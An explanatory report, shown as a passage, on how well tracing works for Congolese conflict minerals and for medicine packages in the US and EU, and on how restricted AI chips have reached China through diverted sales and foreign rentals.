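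If Congolese ore leaves Rwanda labelled as Rwandan, the country's exports should exceed what its mines can produce. The UN Group of Experts accused Rwanda's development board of inflating production figures to hide such a gap. The board claimed 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year for the three ores, which contradicted the national statistics office, independent geological studies and ITSCI's records. Government spokesperson Yolande Makolo said in response that Rwanda has a regulated, formal mining sector with investment in processing, according to Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025).

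Even the disputed claim is well below the 13,295 tonnes that Rwanda officially exported in 2025. Legal re-exports, sales from stock and growth in mining could explain part of the difference. In a statement on the Group's June 2026 report, ITSCI compared the official exports with its own records:

| Rwandan exports in 2025 (tonnes) | Traced by ITSCI | Official figure | Share traced |
|---|---|---|---|
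| Tin | 3,326 | 7,700 | 43% |
| Tantalum | 2,038 | about 2,600 | about 78% |
| Tungsten | about 1,280 | about 2,950 | about 43% |
| Total | 6,646 | 13,295 | 50% |

(The approximate figures follow from the totals and yearly changes that ITSCI gives. The official tin figure probably includes some smelted metal.)

Official exports rose by 33% in 2025, while the amount ITSCI traced fell by 11%. ITSCI concludes that the growth can't have passed through its system, and the totals support this. But some of the ore it did trace could still have been smuggled. Some legal producers moved to other schemes or lost their tags that year, and smuggled ore could have replaced theirs without raising the traced total.

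ITSCI also rejects Global Witness's description of it as the dominant system in Rwanda. The objection is fair for tin and tungsten. But ITSCI still traced most of the official exports of coltan, the subject of the investigation, and 62% of the 3,264 tonnes of coltan that other countries recorded importing from Rwanda. Those imports exceed Rwanda's own export figure by roughly 650 tonnes, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons such as shipping delays.

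Global Witness identified seven companies that shipped 85% of Rwanda's coltan, and concluded from interviews with smugglers that at least five of those companies bought conflict coltan. ITSCI replied that the report had not tied any specific shipment to the financing of conflict. Few investigators could meet that standard, because a shipment can't be traced to a mine once the ore has been blended. There is strong evidence that large amounts of Rubaya's ore left through Rwanda, but much weaker evidence of how much each company shipped.

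ITSCI had suspended six exporters by mid-2026. Global Witness noted that three suspended exporters switched to another programme. It thinks conflict coltan has probably also entered Better Mining, a rival scheme that RMI fully recognised in 2022.

The International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, a body of African states, set up a commission of inquiry in August 2025 over Rwanda's objections, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025). By then M23 was expanding in South Kivu, where it came to control nearly half of tin and coltan production and took Nzibira, the trading centre at issue in 2022.

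Amnesty International has since documented forced labour at Rubaya and at Lomera, a gold site, and the killing of 18 miners across the two sites. It has called on companies to stop buying gold and coltan from Rwanda until the government shows that the trafficking has ended, as reported in allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026). ITSCI opposes any blanket withdrawal, arguing that Rwanda does mine coltan and that a boycott would hurt its miners. That concern deserves some weight, given what followed the 2011 boycott.

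### Why gold did worse

A million dollars' worth of coltan weighs about 23 tonnes at $44 a kilogram. The same value of gold weighs 13 kilograms at the average 2024 price of roughly $77,000 a kilogram, and fits in a backpack. Coltan smugglers therefore need trucks, which observers can count, as well as roads and tolerant border guards.

Anyone with a small furnace can melt gold, and a bar cast from the output of ten mines looks the same as a bar from one mine. Gold therefore reaches the international market without passing through a chokepoint like the smelters for tin, tantalum and tungsten.

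The payments are hard to follow as well. In Ituri, a province north of the Kivus, the UN Group of Experts described traders who smuggle gold to Uganda, spend the proceeds on goods such as rice and palm oil, and sell those at a profit back home, so no money has to cross the border through a bank. Other traders own microfinance banks that lend to mining cooperatives, which must then sell their gold to the traders. A business partner of one of these traders co-owned the only official gold-buying house in Bunia, the provincial capital, so a smuggling network partly controlled the legal route to market too.

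Armed groups controlled nearly all the mines in the two gold territories the Group examined and kept government mining officials out. Members of parliament each paid one militia $10,000 a month to protect their illegal operations.

Most of the smuggled gold went to Kampala. Uganda exported nearly $3.5 billion of gold in 2024, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*. That is about 45 tonnes at the average price, and the UN experts consider a large part of it ineligible for trade. The exact share is unknown because nobody keeps a tag count to compare with the exports. UN investigators estimated that 98% of the gold produced in Congo in 2013 left the country illegally, so the official export figures captured almost none of the trade. This may help explain why GAO found more violence around gold mines but not around mines for the other minerals.

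### Diamonds

Diamonds are also easy to carry, and governments have certified international shipments of rough stones since 2003 under the Kimberley Process. Its founding document defines conflict diamonds as rough stones that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. A stone from a field where the national army beats or kills miners can therefore get a valid certificate. Each certificate also covers a sealed parcel instead of individual stones. It has to name the country of origin only if the whole parcel comes from one country, so a trading hub can combine stones from several countries and re-export them as "mixed origin". The next buyer then has an assurance that every stone entered the system legally, but can't tell from the certificate where any of them was mined. The scheme doesn't cover cut and polished stones.

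### Testing the ore itself

Chemical fingerprinting could check where coltan came from without relying on tags. *Can the provenance of the conflict minerals columbite and tantalite be ascertained by laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy?* (Harmon et al., 2011) describes a method that vaporises tiny spots on samples with a laser and analyses the light they give off. A statistical model assigned the samples to the correct geographic source more than 90% of the time. Germany's geological survey, the BGR, has developed a slower laboratory method that measures many individual grains from a bag and compares them with reference samples from the mine on the label.

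Whether 90% accuracy is good enough depends on how common smuggling is. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of smuggled bags and 90% of legitimate ones. If 5% of 1,000 bags are smuggled, the test flags 45 of them along with 95 legitimate bags, so about two thirds of the flags are wrong. If half the bags are smuggled, 90% of the flags are correct. The method is therefore more useful for checking a suspicious exporter than for screening a mostly legitimate trade.

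In practice the test could be less accurate where it matters most, in eastern Congo and Rwanda. Deposits there belong to the same geological belt, so they are harder to tell apart than deposits on different continents. The laboratory also needs reference samples from every relevant mine, and M23 tightly restricts access to the mines it holds. Grain-by-grain analysis can detect blending if the second source makes up enough of the mixture. But the test has to happen before smelting.

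### What made tracing easier or harder

The minerals' bulk did more than any tag to make them traceable. Tracing was also easier where one organisation issued all the tags and could compare them with a mine's capacity, and it became harder once exporters could choose between schemes.

The state's attitude mattered even more, because government agents do the weighing and tagging. ITSCI could withdraw its tags from Masisi, but it depended on Rwandan agents to reject the same ore once it crossed the border. Global Witness and Amnesty accuse Rwandan officials of assisting the smuggling. More frequent spot checks would do little to stop an official who wants the false entry made.

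Government choices mattered as well as physical properties. Diamonds are as easy to smuggle as gold, but nobody melts them, and a large stone stays a distinct object until someone cuts it. Governments could have required a separate record for each valuable stone, but they chose to certify parcels. Tags on tin, tantalum and tungsten often failed to keep smuggled ore out, but they produced a count that outsiders could compare with official exports. That comparison is how we know that half of Rwanda's exports in 2025 passed through another system or none.

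## What has tracing every package of medicine achieved?

Tracing has made it possible to tell whether a single package of medicine is genuine, which is often impossible with batch records. Nobody has shown that it has reduced counterfeiting. The United States and the European Union both spent years getting their systems to work, and counterfeits were probably rare in their pharmacies beforehand, so any improvement would be hard to see.

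Medicine should be relatively easy to trace. Unlike ore, a sealed box of tablets stays the same object from the factory to the pharmacy. Its maker already prints a label for it, and the firms that handle it need licences they can lose.

### One package in the US system

Under the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) of 2013, the manufacturer of a bottle of 30 HIV tablets, for example, prints a barcode containing a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. Only the serial number is unique to the bottle.

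When the manufacturer sells the bottle to a distributor, it sends an electronic record of the sale, which includes these four items, and a statement vouching for the transaction. The distributor does the same when it sells the bottle to a pharmacy. Each firm must keep its records for six years, according to NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards.

Until November 2023, sellers also had to pass on the history of earlier sales, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in an October 2024 exemption notice. The pharmacy now gets a record of only its own purchase. To trace the whole route, an investigator has to ask each firm in turn, back to the manufacturer, and the law requires firms to have systems that let them respond promptly.

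The law requires a closer check in two situations. A pharmacy that suspects something is wrong with a bottle must set it aside and investigate, which can include asking the manufacturer whether it assigned that serial number. A distributor that takes back an unsold bottle must match it to the original sale and verify its serial number before reselling it. Otherwise, a bottle that looks normal and arrives with a normal record can reach a patient without anyone checking its number with the manufacturer.

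Firms must also trade only with "authorised" partners, meaning those with the necessary licence or registration. This keeps out anonymous sellers, but a licensed wholesaler can still buy from criminals.

### Printing the codes was the easy part

Electronic tracing of every package was due on 27 November 2023, ten years after Congress passed the Act. In August 2023, the FDA gave everyone another year. In October 2024, it replaced that deadline with a series of later ones for firms that had at least started connecting their systems to those of their trading partners. Small pharmacies already had a separate exemption.

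| Type of firm | Full tracing required from |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Distributors | 27 August 2025 |
| Pharmacies with more than 25 staff | 27 November 2025 |
| Smaller pharmacies | 27 November 2027 |

The FDA postponed the last deadline, November 2026, by a year, as its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* explains. The agency is using the time to assess whether small pharmacies, which have less money for the necessary systems, can do the work. The staff limit counts full-time pharmacists and technicians across the whole company, so a business with several shops can still qualify.

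A manufacturer can print serial numbers on its own, but it has to work with each trading partner to exchange data. The two firms must set up a connection, share basic product data, get the format right and decide how to handle errors, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Gradually Working Toward Data Interoperability for DSCSA*. A manufacturer with 30 distributors has to do this 30 times. Exchanges still go wrong for mundane reasons. Pharmacies told the FDA in September 2025 that their contracts often didn't specify how the data would arrive or whom to contact about mistakes, according to Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*.

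Once firms had connected, the data often didn't match the boxes. In August 2023, the head of the software company LSPedia said her customers' data had a 10% error rate, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A year later, the chain pharmacies' association wrote that only 25% to 50% of the products its members received had accurate and complete data. By late September 2024, trade groups were telling the FDA that a quarter of packages still had inaccurate data on any given day, according to the legal blog Health Law Advisor.

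A buyer isn't supposed to accept or resell a package whose data is missing or wrong. Given these errors, strict enforcement that autumn could have held up genuine medicine, about a quarter of all packages, including drugs already in short supply. The FDA cited this risk as its reason for postponing.

Accuracy improved a lot over the next year. In a June 2025 survey of distributors, a median of 98.5% of items had accurate data (Eglovitch, 2025, *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August deadline*). The distributors' association also reported accurate data for over 93% of order lines (Packaging World, *Improving DSCSA Data Exchange Accuracy During the FDA’s Phased Exemption Periods*). The two figures are compatible if one bad record makes a whole line count as inaccurate. If errors were independent and each package had a 98.5% chance of accurate data, a line of five packages would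 be fully accurate about 93% of the time.

If the next sale, from distributor to pharmacy, also reaches 98.5%, about 3% of packages will arrive with a fault somewhere in their record. A pharmacy that receives 1,000 packages a week would have 30 to sort out. Some faults come from badly printed barcodes, incorrect coding and wrongly configured scanners (Eglovitch, 2025, *Manufacturers largely met May DSCSA deadline without major issues, experts say*).

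The industry's own surveys also show improvement. Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *DSCSA Implementation Survey Results* (2025) reports that the share of distributors routinely receiving complete data from at least 80% of their suppliers rose from 4% in June 2024 to 93% by September 2025. Among pharmacies, the share rose from 24% to 70%. The samples were small and changed each time. Only 16 distributors answered the last survey, and only 15 organisations of any kind answered all four.

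In each survey, about four in ten pharmacies said they weren't assessing the quality of the data they received, even though pharmacies are the last to handle a package before the patient.

### Europe checks at the pharmacy

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive avoids much of this exchange between firms. Since February 2019, manufacturers have had to put a unique code and a tamper-evident seal on each pack of prescription medicine. They upload the code to a European hub connected to national databases. When a pharmacist scans the pack to dispense it, the national database checks that the code exists and is still active, then marks it as used.

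Distributors don't have to check packs that come straight from the manufacturer, and nobody has to register every sale. The system therefore can't show where a pack is, according to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024). In return, each firm needs to connect only to the database, not to every trading partner.

Each code works only once, so a second attempt to use it sets off an alarm, according to *securPharm* (2026) by ABDA, the German pharmacists' federation. The US check has no such step. If a counterfeiter copies one genuine serial number onto 1,000 fake boxes, a manufacturer who checks only whether it issued the number will confirm it every time. In the EU, at most one of the 1,001 boxes, counting the genuine one, can get through without an alarm, and it may be a fake.

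This only works if pharmacists mark packs as used. In September 2023, they failed to mark 26%. A pack dispensed this way leaves behind an active code, which a counterfeiter could copy and use. By December 2025, the share marked as used had risen to 90%, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*. EMVO, the organisation that runs the European hub, puts the total at about 10 billion packs a year (EMVO, 2025), so the remaining 10% would still leave around a billion active codes a year that should have been deactivated.

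Some pharmacists admitted to skipping the step because they were getting too many alarms they suspected were false. In the early years, about 3% of scans set off a false alarm, or about six a day for a pharmacy that dispenses 200 packs daily. Common causes were codes that manufacturers had uploaded wrongly or not at all, bad scanner settings and outdated pharmacy software, according to ECA Academy's *Track & Trace*.

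EMVO warned that holding back every pack that raised an alarm could leave up to 2,000 products in short supply, according to RAPS. Pharmacists could therefore dispense these packs after checking the packaging carefully. Six member states still allowed this in March 2024. Europe and the United States reached the same compromise by different routes, because neither could enforce its rule strictly while most mismatches were clerical.

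The alert rate has since fallen to 0.08%, or about one alarm every six days for the same pharmacy. EMVO had originally wanted at least a 100-fold reduction, to 0.03%, before countries stopped tolerating alarms. Some countries have lower rates. Finland's was about 0.01% in 2025, according to Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish system. Finnish users make about 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, so the country gets around 45 alarms a day, few enough to investigate individually. Ireland's rate was already about 0.05% in 2023. Since May 2022, Irish pharmacies have had to hold every flagged pack until someone explains the alarm and rules out falsification, according to the Irish Pharmacy Union.

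Across Europe, the system handles about 14 billion transactions a year. At an alarm rate of 0.08%, that is roughly 11 million alarms a year. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted only 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicine between 2019 and the Commission's report in July 2024. That count leaves out medicines approved only nationally, and one case can involve many packs.

Almost all alarms must be false, though there is no exact figure because countries classify alarms differently and don't report them centrally. Even if each of the 11 cases had involved 1,000 packs, and all those packs had set off alarms in a single year, about 99.9% of that year's alarms would have been false.

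### HIV medicines with invented histories

Gilead (2021), which makes the HIV medicines Biktarvy and Descovy, warned that unauthorised distributors were selling tampered bottles to US pharmacies. The bottles were genuine, but they had counterfeit seals or labels and contained the wrong tablets. In a lawsuit unsealed in January 2022, Gilead alleged that a network had sold 85,247 bottles over two years with falsified supply chain documents (pharmaphorum, *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network*). The suppliers had bought many of them from homeless or addicted patients, according to Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022). Gilead's count includes genuine medicine with false papers as well as fake pills (BioSpace, *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*).

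The best-documented seller is Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler. Between April 2020 and September 2021, its owners paid more than $92.8 million for over 28,000 bottles of black-market HIV drugs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. One supplier bought bottles from patients on the street, removed the prescription labels and shipped them in whatever boxes he could find, including a diaper box.

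False papers made it look as though the bottles had come from legitimate distributors. Trial exhibits in Partnership for Safe Medicines' *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd* show that in August 2020, co-owner Charles Boyd told a supplier which chain of firms to list on the custody document. Another co-owner, Adam Brosius, joked about disputed documents, "just fill in whatever info you want".

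Pharmacies noticed the wrong drugs in bottles before anyone exposed the paperwork. They complained as early as August 2020 and reported such mix-ups at least a dozen times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*. One patient unknowingly took an antipsychotic and was unconscious for 24 hours. In a warning letter, the FDA (2023) told Safe Chain that physically examining one lot, whose original seals someone had replaced, might have prevented its sale.

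The documents did reveal the fraud once the manufacturer, Gilead, examined them. In April 2021, eight months after the first complaints, Gilead told Safe Chain's lawyers that, judging by the custody documents, none of Safe Chain's Gilead medicines were legitimate. Safe Chain still went on dealing in black-market HIV drugs until September.

In March 2026, a judge sentenced Charles Boyd to 20 years in prison and his brother Patrick to 18. The case is under appeal. Most of that time came from fraud charges. Wire fraud carried a maximum of 20 years per count, compared with three for shipping misbranded drugs, and Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Counterfeit drug crimes typically earn light sentences* (2026) credits the fraud counts with raising the penalties.

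Safe Chain's sales predate electronic tracing of every package, so they aren't evidence that the new system fails, though it might still have missed them. A bottle bought from a patient has a genuine serial number, and the manufacturer would confirm having issued it. A full trace would reveal the forgery, because the distributor named in the forged record would have no matching sale, but someone would have to become suspicious and request the trace. The EU's method would probably have caught such a bottle sooner, because the first pharmacy would already have deactivated its code.

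Fake HIV medicine has continued to turn up. In January 2025, a patient found that a sealed bottle of Biktarvy was eight tablets short. It had an old lot number, a false expiry date and the misspelling "Manfacturaded", according to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences v Heal the World Pharmacy* (2025). Comparing the expiry date with the manufacturer's record for that lot could have exposed the problem before the patient noticed it. Gilead (2026) has since accused another pharmacy in Queens, New York, of selling counterfeits.

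### Counterfeit Ozempic

Ozempic is Novo Nordisk's brand of semaglutide, a diabetes injection in heavy demand for weight loss. On 3 April 2025, Novo Nordisk told the FDA that several hundred counterfeit units were in the US supply chain, and six days later the agency seized the ones it had identified, according to an FDA bulletin. The counterfeits had an authentic lot number but fake serial numbers (WGCU, 2025). A pharmacist could have detected every one by checking its serial number, but not by checking the lot number alone.

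In an earlier case, the FDA seized thousands of units and told pharmacies to look for one lot number combined with one serial number, according to NewsNation's *FDA warns of fake Ozempic in US drug supply chain*. The same serial number on several boxes would prove that someone had copied it, but a pharmacy with only one of those boxes can't see the duplicates. Detecting them requires comparing scans from many pharmacies, which the EU databases do automatically. The US has no central database of this kind.

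In December 2025, FDA (2025) announced that it had seized dozens more counterfeits from the legitimate supply chain, again with an authentic lot number. By then the deadlines for manufacturers, distributors and larger pharmacies had all passed. The seizures shrank from thousands to hundreds to dozens, but three cases are too few to show a trend, and the size of a seizure depends partly on how early someone notices the counterfeits. It is unclear whether routine scanning found any of these units.

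### Has there been less counterfeiting?

The European Commission concluded in 2024 that it couldn't firmly assess the directive's effect. Regulators hadn't counted falsified medicines consistently before 2019, so there is no baseline. EMA's records show 30 potential cases from 2011 to 2016 and 11 confirmed ones since 2019, but potential and confirmed cases aren't comparable.

The numbers are also very small, with eleven cases in about five years, or roughly two a year. If the true rate stayed at two, chance alone would produce between zero and four cases in about 95% of years, so the rate could halve without anyone noticing for a long time. Better detection could also hide an improvement by increasing the number of cases found. The SEC raised a similar objection to GAO's data on violence in Congo.

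The law may not have had much to improve, since all the national regulators that answered the Commission's survey thought their supply chains had been safe before it. Between 10.5% and 25% of medicines worldwide are substandard or falsified, according to the best estimates cited in *The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders*, but there are far fewer examples in richer countries. A system that did little in Germany might achieve more in a country with many fake medicines, if its pharmacies could afford to run it.

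The Commission does credit the directive with keeping illegal products outside the legal supply chain by making it harder to bring them in. This is plausible, because most detected falsifications were in illegal channels such as unauthorised websites. But scans at pharmacies don't protect patients who buy from such websites. In 2025, Ireland's medicines regulator, the HPRA, detained 763,027 dosage units of illegal medicines. They included almost 14,000 packages ordered by members of the public, nearly three times as many as in 2024. A significant share of these were supposedly GLP-1 products, the class of drugs that includes Ozempic. Demand for weight-loss drugs is a more likely cause of that increase than criminals moving away from pharmacies.

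US evidence can't settle the question yet either. Larger pharmacies have had to comply for only a year, and small ones don't have to until late 2027. Researchers could use the staggered deadlines to compare counterfeits found in the two groups before and after each date, but somebody would have to search both groups equally hard. If inspectors relied on reports from pharmacies with working scanners, the better-protected group might appear to have more fakes.

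### Recalls

Package records are probably most useful for recalls, when a manufacturer or regulator finds a defect that puts patients at risk and the company has to withdraw the affected batches. Defects are much more common than confirmed fakes. EMA received 553 reports of suspected quality defects in 2025 and confirmed 167, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

Recalls are also less affected by bad data. Unlike smugglers, most people holding a faulty package want it found, so errors in its record are likely to be accidental. If 97% of packages have a correct record, the company can locate about 97% of the faulty ones directly and search for the rest by lot number. False alarms also take less work to resolve, since a pharmacist who gets one only has to check a shelf.

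Lot numbers are enough to identify the affected packages when a whole batch is faulty, but serial numbers help when only part of it is. Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 refrigerated packages from one batch to each of ten distributors, and one distributor leaves 1,200 of its packages in a warm warehouse over a weekend. With lot records alone, the manufacturer would probably have to recall all 5,000 of that distributor's packages. With serial numbers, it could recall just the 1,200 and contact the pharmacies that bought them. The other 3,800 would remain available, which matters if the drug is scarce.

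The US system suits this job better than the European one because it records who bought each package. Warning the users of models derived from a faulty AI model would require a similar record. The EU system can't identify buyers, but *Combating falsified drugs*, in Bioscience Today, notes that a scan can flag a recalled batch, so a pharmacy can stop a faulty pack at the counter. Neither system records which patients have already taken a package home, so pharmacies have to find them in their own prescription records.

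These advantages follow from how the records work, but little experience yet confirms them. Most US firms did not have to answer recall requests from package-level records until 2025. Small pharmacies can use their older methods until November 2027, so a manufacturer recalling those 1,200 packages might still have to ask some small pharmacies to search their shelves by lot number and return good packages along with the bad.

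## How have restricted AI chips reached buyers in China?

Many restricted chips reached China through a company in another country, which bought them in an ordinary sale, told the seller it would use them itself, and then shipped them on. Chip smugglers need to falsify the destination of their goods, not the origin as ore smugglers in Congo did. Chinese companies have also used restricted chips legally, mainly by renting them in foreign data centres.

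Smuggling may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, though the estimates are very uncertain. The export controls have probably still left China with much less than it wanted to buy.

### What a seller has to find out

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The regulations score each chip on "total processing performance", which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023, the controls have covered any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, and some that score lower.

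An exporter needs a licence to send a restricted AI chip to China, or to sell one to a company anywhere outside the United States whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. But it generally didn't need a licence to sell to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, at least until November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced an extension of the licence requirement to five more countries.

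The exporter is responsible for finding out who will use the chips. Buyers commonly sign a certificate that names the user and states that the chips will not go to China. The regulations treat a seller who is aware that diversion is highly likely as knowing about it, so sellers can't ignore obvious warning signs. But a seller who believed a convincing lie has a much better defence.

The restrictions stay with a chip after its sale, so a Malaysian owner would need a US licence to send it to China. But no record goes with the chip, whereas US medicine rules require every seller to pass a record to the next holder. Chip exporters have to keep their own papers for five years, and nobody has a general duty to know where a chip is a year after the sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended a new duty to notify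 the government of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Congress is still considering whether to require tracking.

### Buyers that looked legitimate

In October 2023, a man from Atlanta ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, supposedly for a firm in Thailand. He signed a certificate saying that the servers weren't going to China. Exporting 600 of them there would have required a licence. Prosecutors allege that he and two partners had always meant to send the servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

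The order failed because the sellers kept asking questions. When the hardware company was preparing a compliance review, the buyer asked it to copy his partners into the emails. The company noticed that one partner's business was in China and that nobody from the Thai firm was on the thread. The chips' designer then could not verify the user in Thailand. By then the buyer had paid more than $20 million. In April 2024, he allegedly tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, with a new certificate, but that deal also failed.

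The certificates did not stop either order. Anyone willing to smuggle chips will also sign a false form, so the certificates may be useful mainly as evidence in court.

Other prosecutions follow a similar pattern. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In a Los Angeles case, the export paperwork looked valid because it named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and shipments to those countries didn't need a licence at the time. Houston prosecutors say a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods as "SANDKYAN", a brand that doesn't exist.

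In the largest case, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro, a US manufacturer, and that brokers diverted most of them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly identifies only $510 million worth as having gone to China, all from April and May 2025. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

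The size of the buyer, which press reports identify as a Bangkok firm called OBON, should have raised doubts early. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calculated that servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. ITSCI makes the same kind of check when it compares a mine's tags with what the mine could produce. The check may work better for chips, because a data centre's power supply is easier to measure than an ore deposit.

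Taiwanese prosecutors have brought a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, and they describe a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as its "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. In the most recent US case, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles allegedly used false paperwork to move more than $300 million of servers through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

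| Case | Alleged size | Status in early December 2026 | Warning sign or disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | 400 A100 chips | Charges filed November 2025 | Property company with no completed deals |
| Houston | 1,776 H100 chips | Plea deal | Invented brand name |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | Charges filed March 2026; one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large | Buyer lacked room for the servers |
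| Orders for Thai firms | $170 million, never completed | Three people charged March 2026 | Partner in China; user not verifiable |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of which entered China | Nine people indicted August 2026 | Alleged insider at Nvidia |
| San Gabriel, California | Over $300 million | Owner arrested October 2026 | False paperwork |

Everything in the table is an allegation except what defendants have admitted in their pleas. (The chip counts for Tampa and Houston come from Epoch AI.)

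The last column doesn't show what started each investigation, which prosecutors often don't disclose. The Thai case is the only one where it is clear who became suspicious first, and even there the announcement leaves open whether the sellers alerted the government. In the Super Micro case, the government had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before the charges became public. The accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers.

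Charges also come late. Those over the Thai order of October 2023 came in March 2026, so prosecutions so far are little guide to smuggling this year. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million on just three reported deals, more than twice the government's yearly budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls.

Smaller shipments may never lead to a prosecution. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) searched trade data on behalf of C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, and found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the value alleged in the Super Micro case. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips in roughly the six months to January 2026, often as one item in a much larger contract.

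### Estimating the total

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, which buy large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers and send some of them to China. CNAS gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts, a plausible range based on reported cases, then ran the model many times with random values from those ranges.

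The 90% range was roughly 17,000 to 772,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. As a separate check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock on offer came to around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has a newer estimate covering everything up to the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity), or about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

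Half of that estimate starts from known cases. Allegations in indictments and press reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has gone unnoticed, so Epoch AI adjusts for both. To see how much the second adjustment matters, suppose that half of the alleged chips, or 141,000, arrived. If investigators and reporters had noticed a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be

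141,000 / 0.25 = 564,000.

The total would be about 176,000 if they had noticed 80%, and 1.4 million if they had noticed 10%. That range is close to Epoch AI's own for this half of the estimate, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million with a median of 530,000. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can measure. Epoch AI's central guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

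The known cases are also concentrated. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, account for about 89% of the 282,000. Megaspeed's share is disputed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and in late 2025 Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies any smuggling. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total falls to about 171,000.

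The other half of the estimate multiplies the number of dealers inside China by what each one sells, then adds chips that bypass dealers. Its median is higher, at 700,000. One weakness is that Epoch AI mostly assumes a dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, a range it took from CNAS. A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 chips through 2025, and it also builds on CNAS's figure for 2024. The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is only modest support because they share so many inputs.

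Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States restricts, so importers there have little reason to hide them, while exporters in Malaysia do have a reason. The gap resembles the one between Rwanda's coltan exports and other countries' imports, though far larger in proportion. Some of it could still come from ordinary servers or from differences in how customs offices record goods.

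Because of the same openness inside China, restricted chips sometimes appear in public records. Grunewald reports that Chinese financing filings show the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Grunewald also reports that Moonshot disputes the filings.

In the highest recent estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the restricted Nvidia hardware that has reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this into as many as 1.5 million chips, which assumes about one kilowatt per chip. If each chip and its share of the cooling needed 1.5 kilowatts, the same power would support one million chips.

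### Renting, buying through subsidiaries and getting a licence

A Chinese company can generally rent restricted chips abroad if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out such chips because they don't have to enter China. Renting can be hard to distinguish from owning, though. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral.

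A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia can't lawfully receive restricted chips without a US licence, because the licence requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. That requirement took effect in November 2023, but for a year it was unclear whether it still applied.

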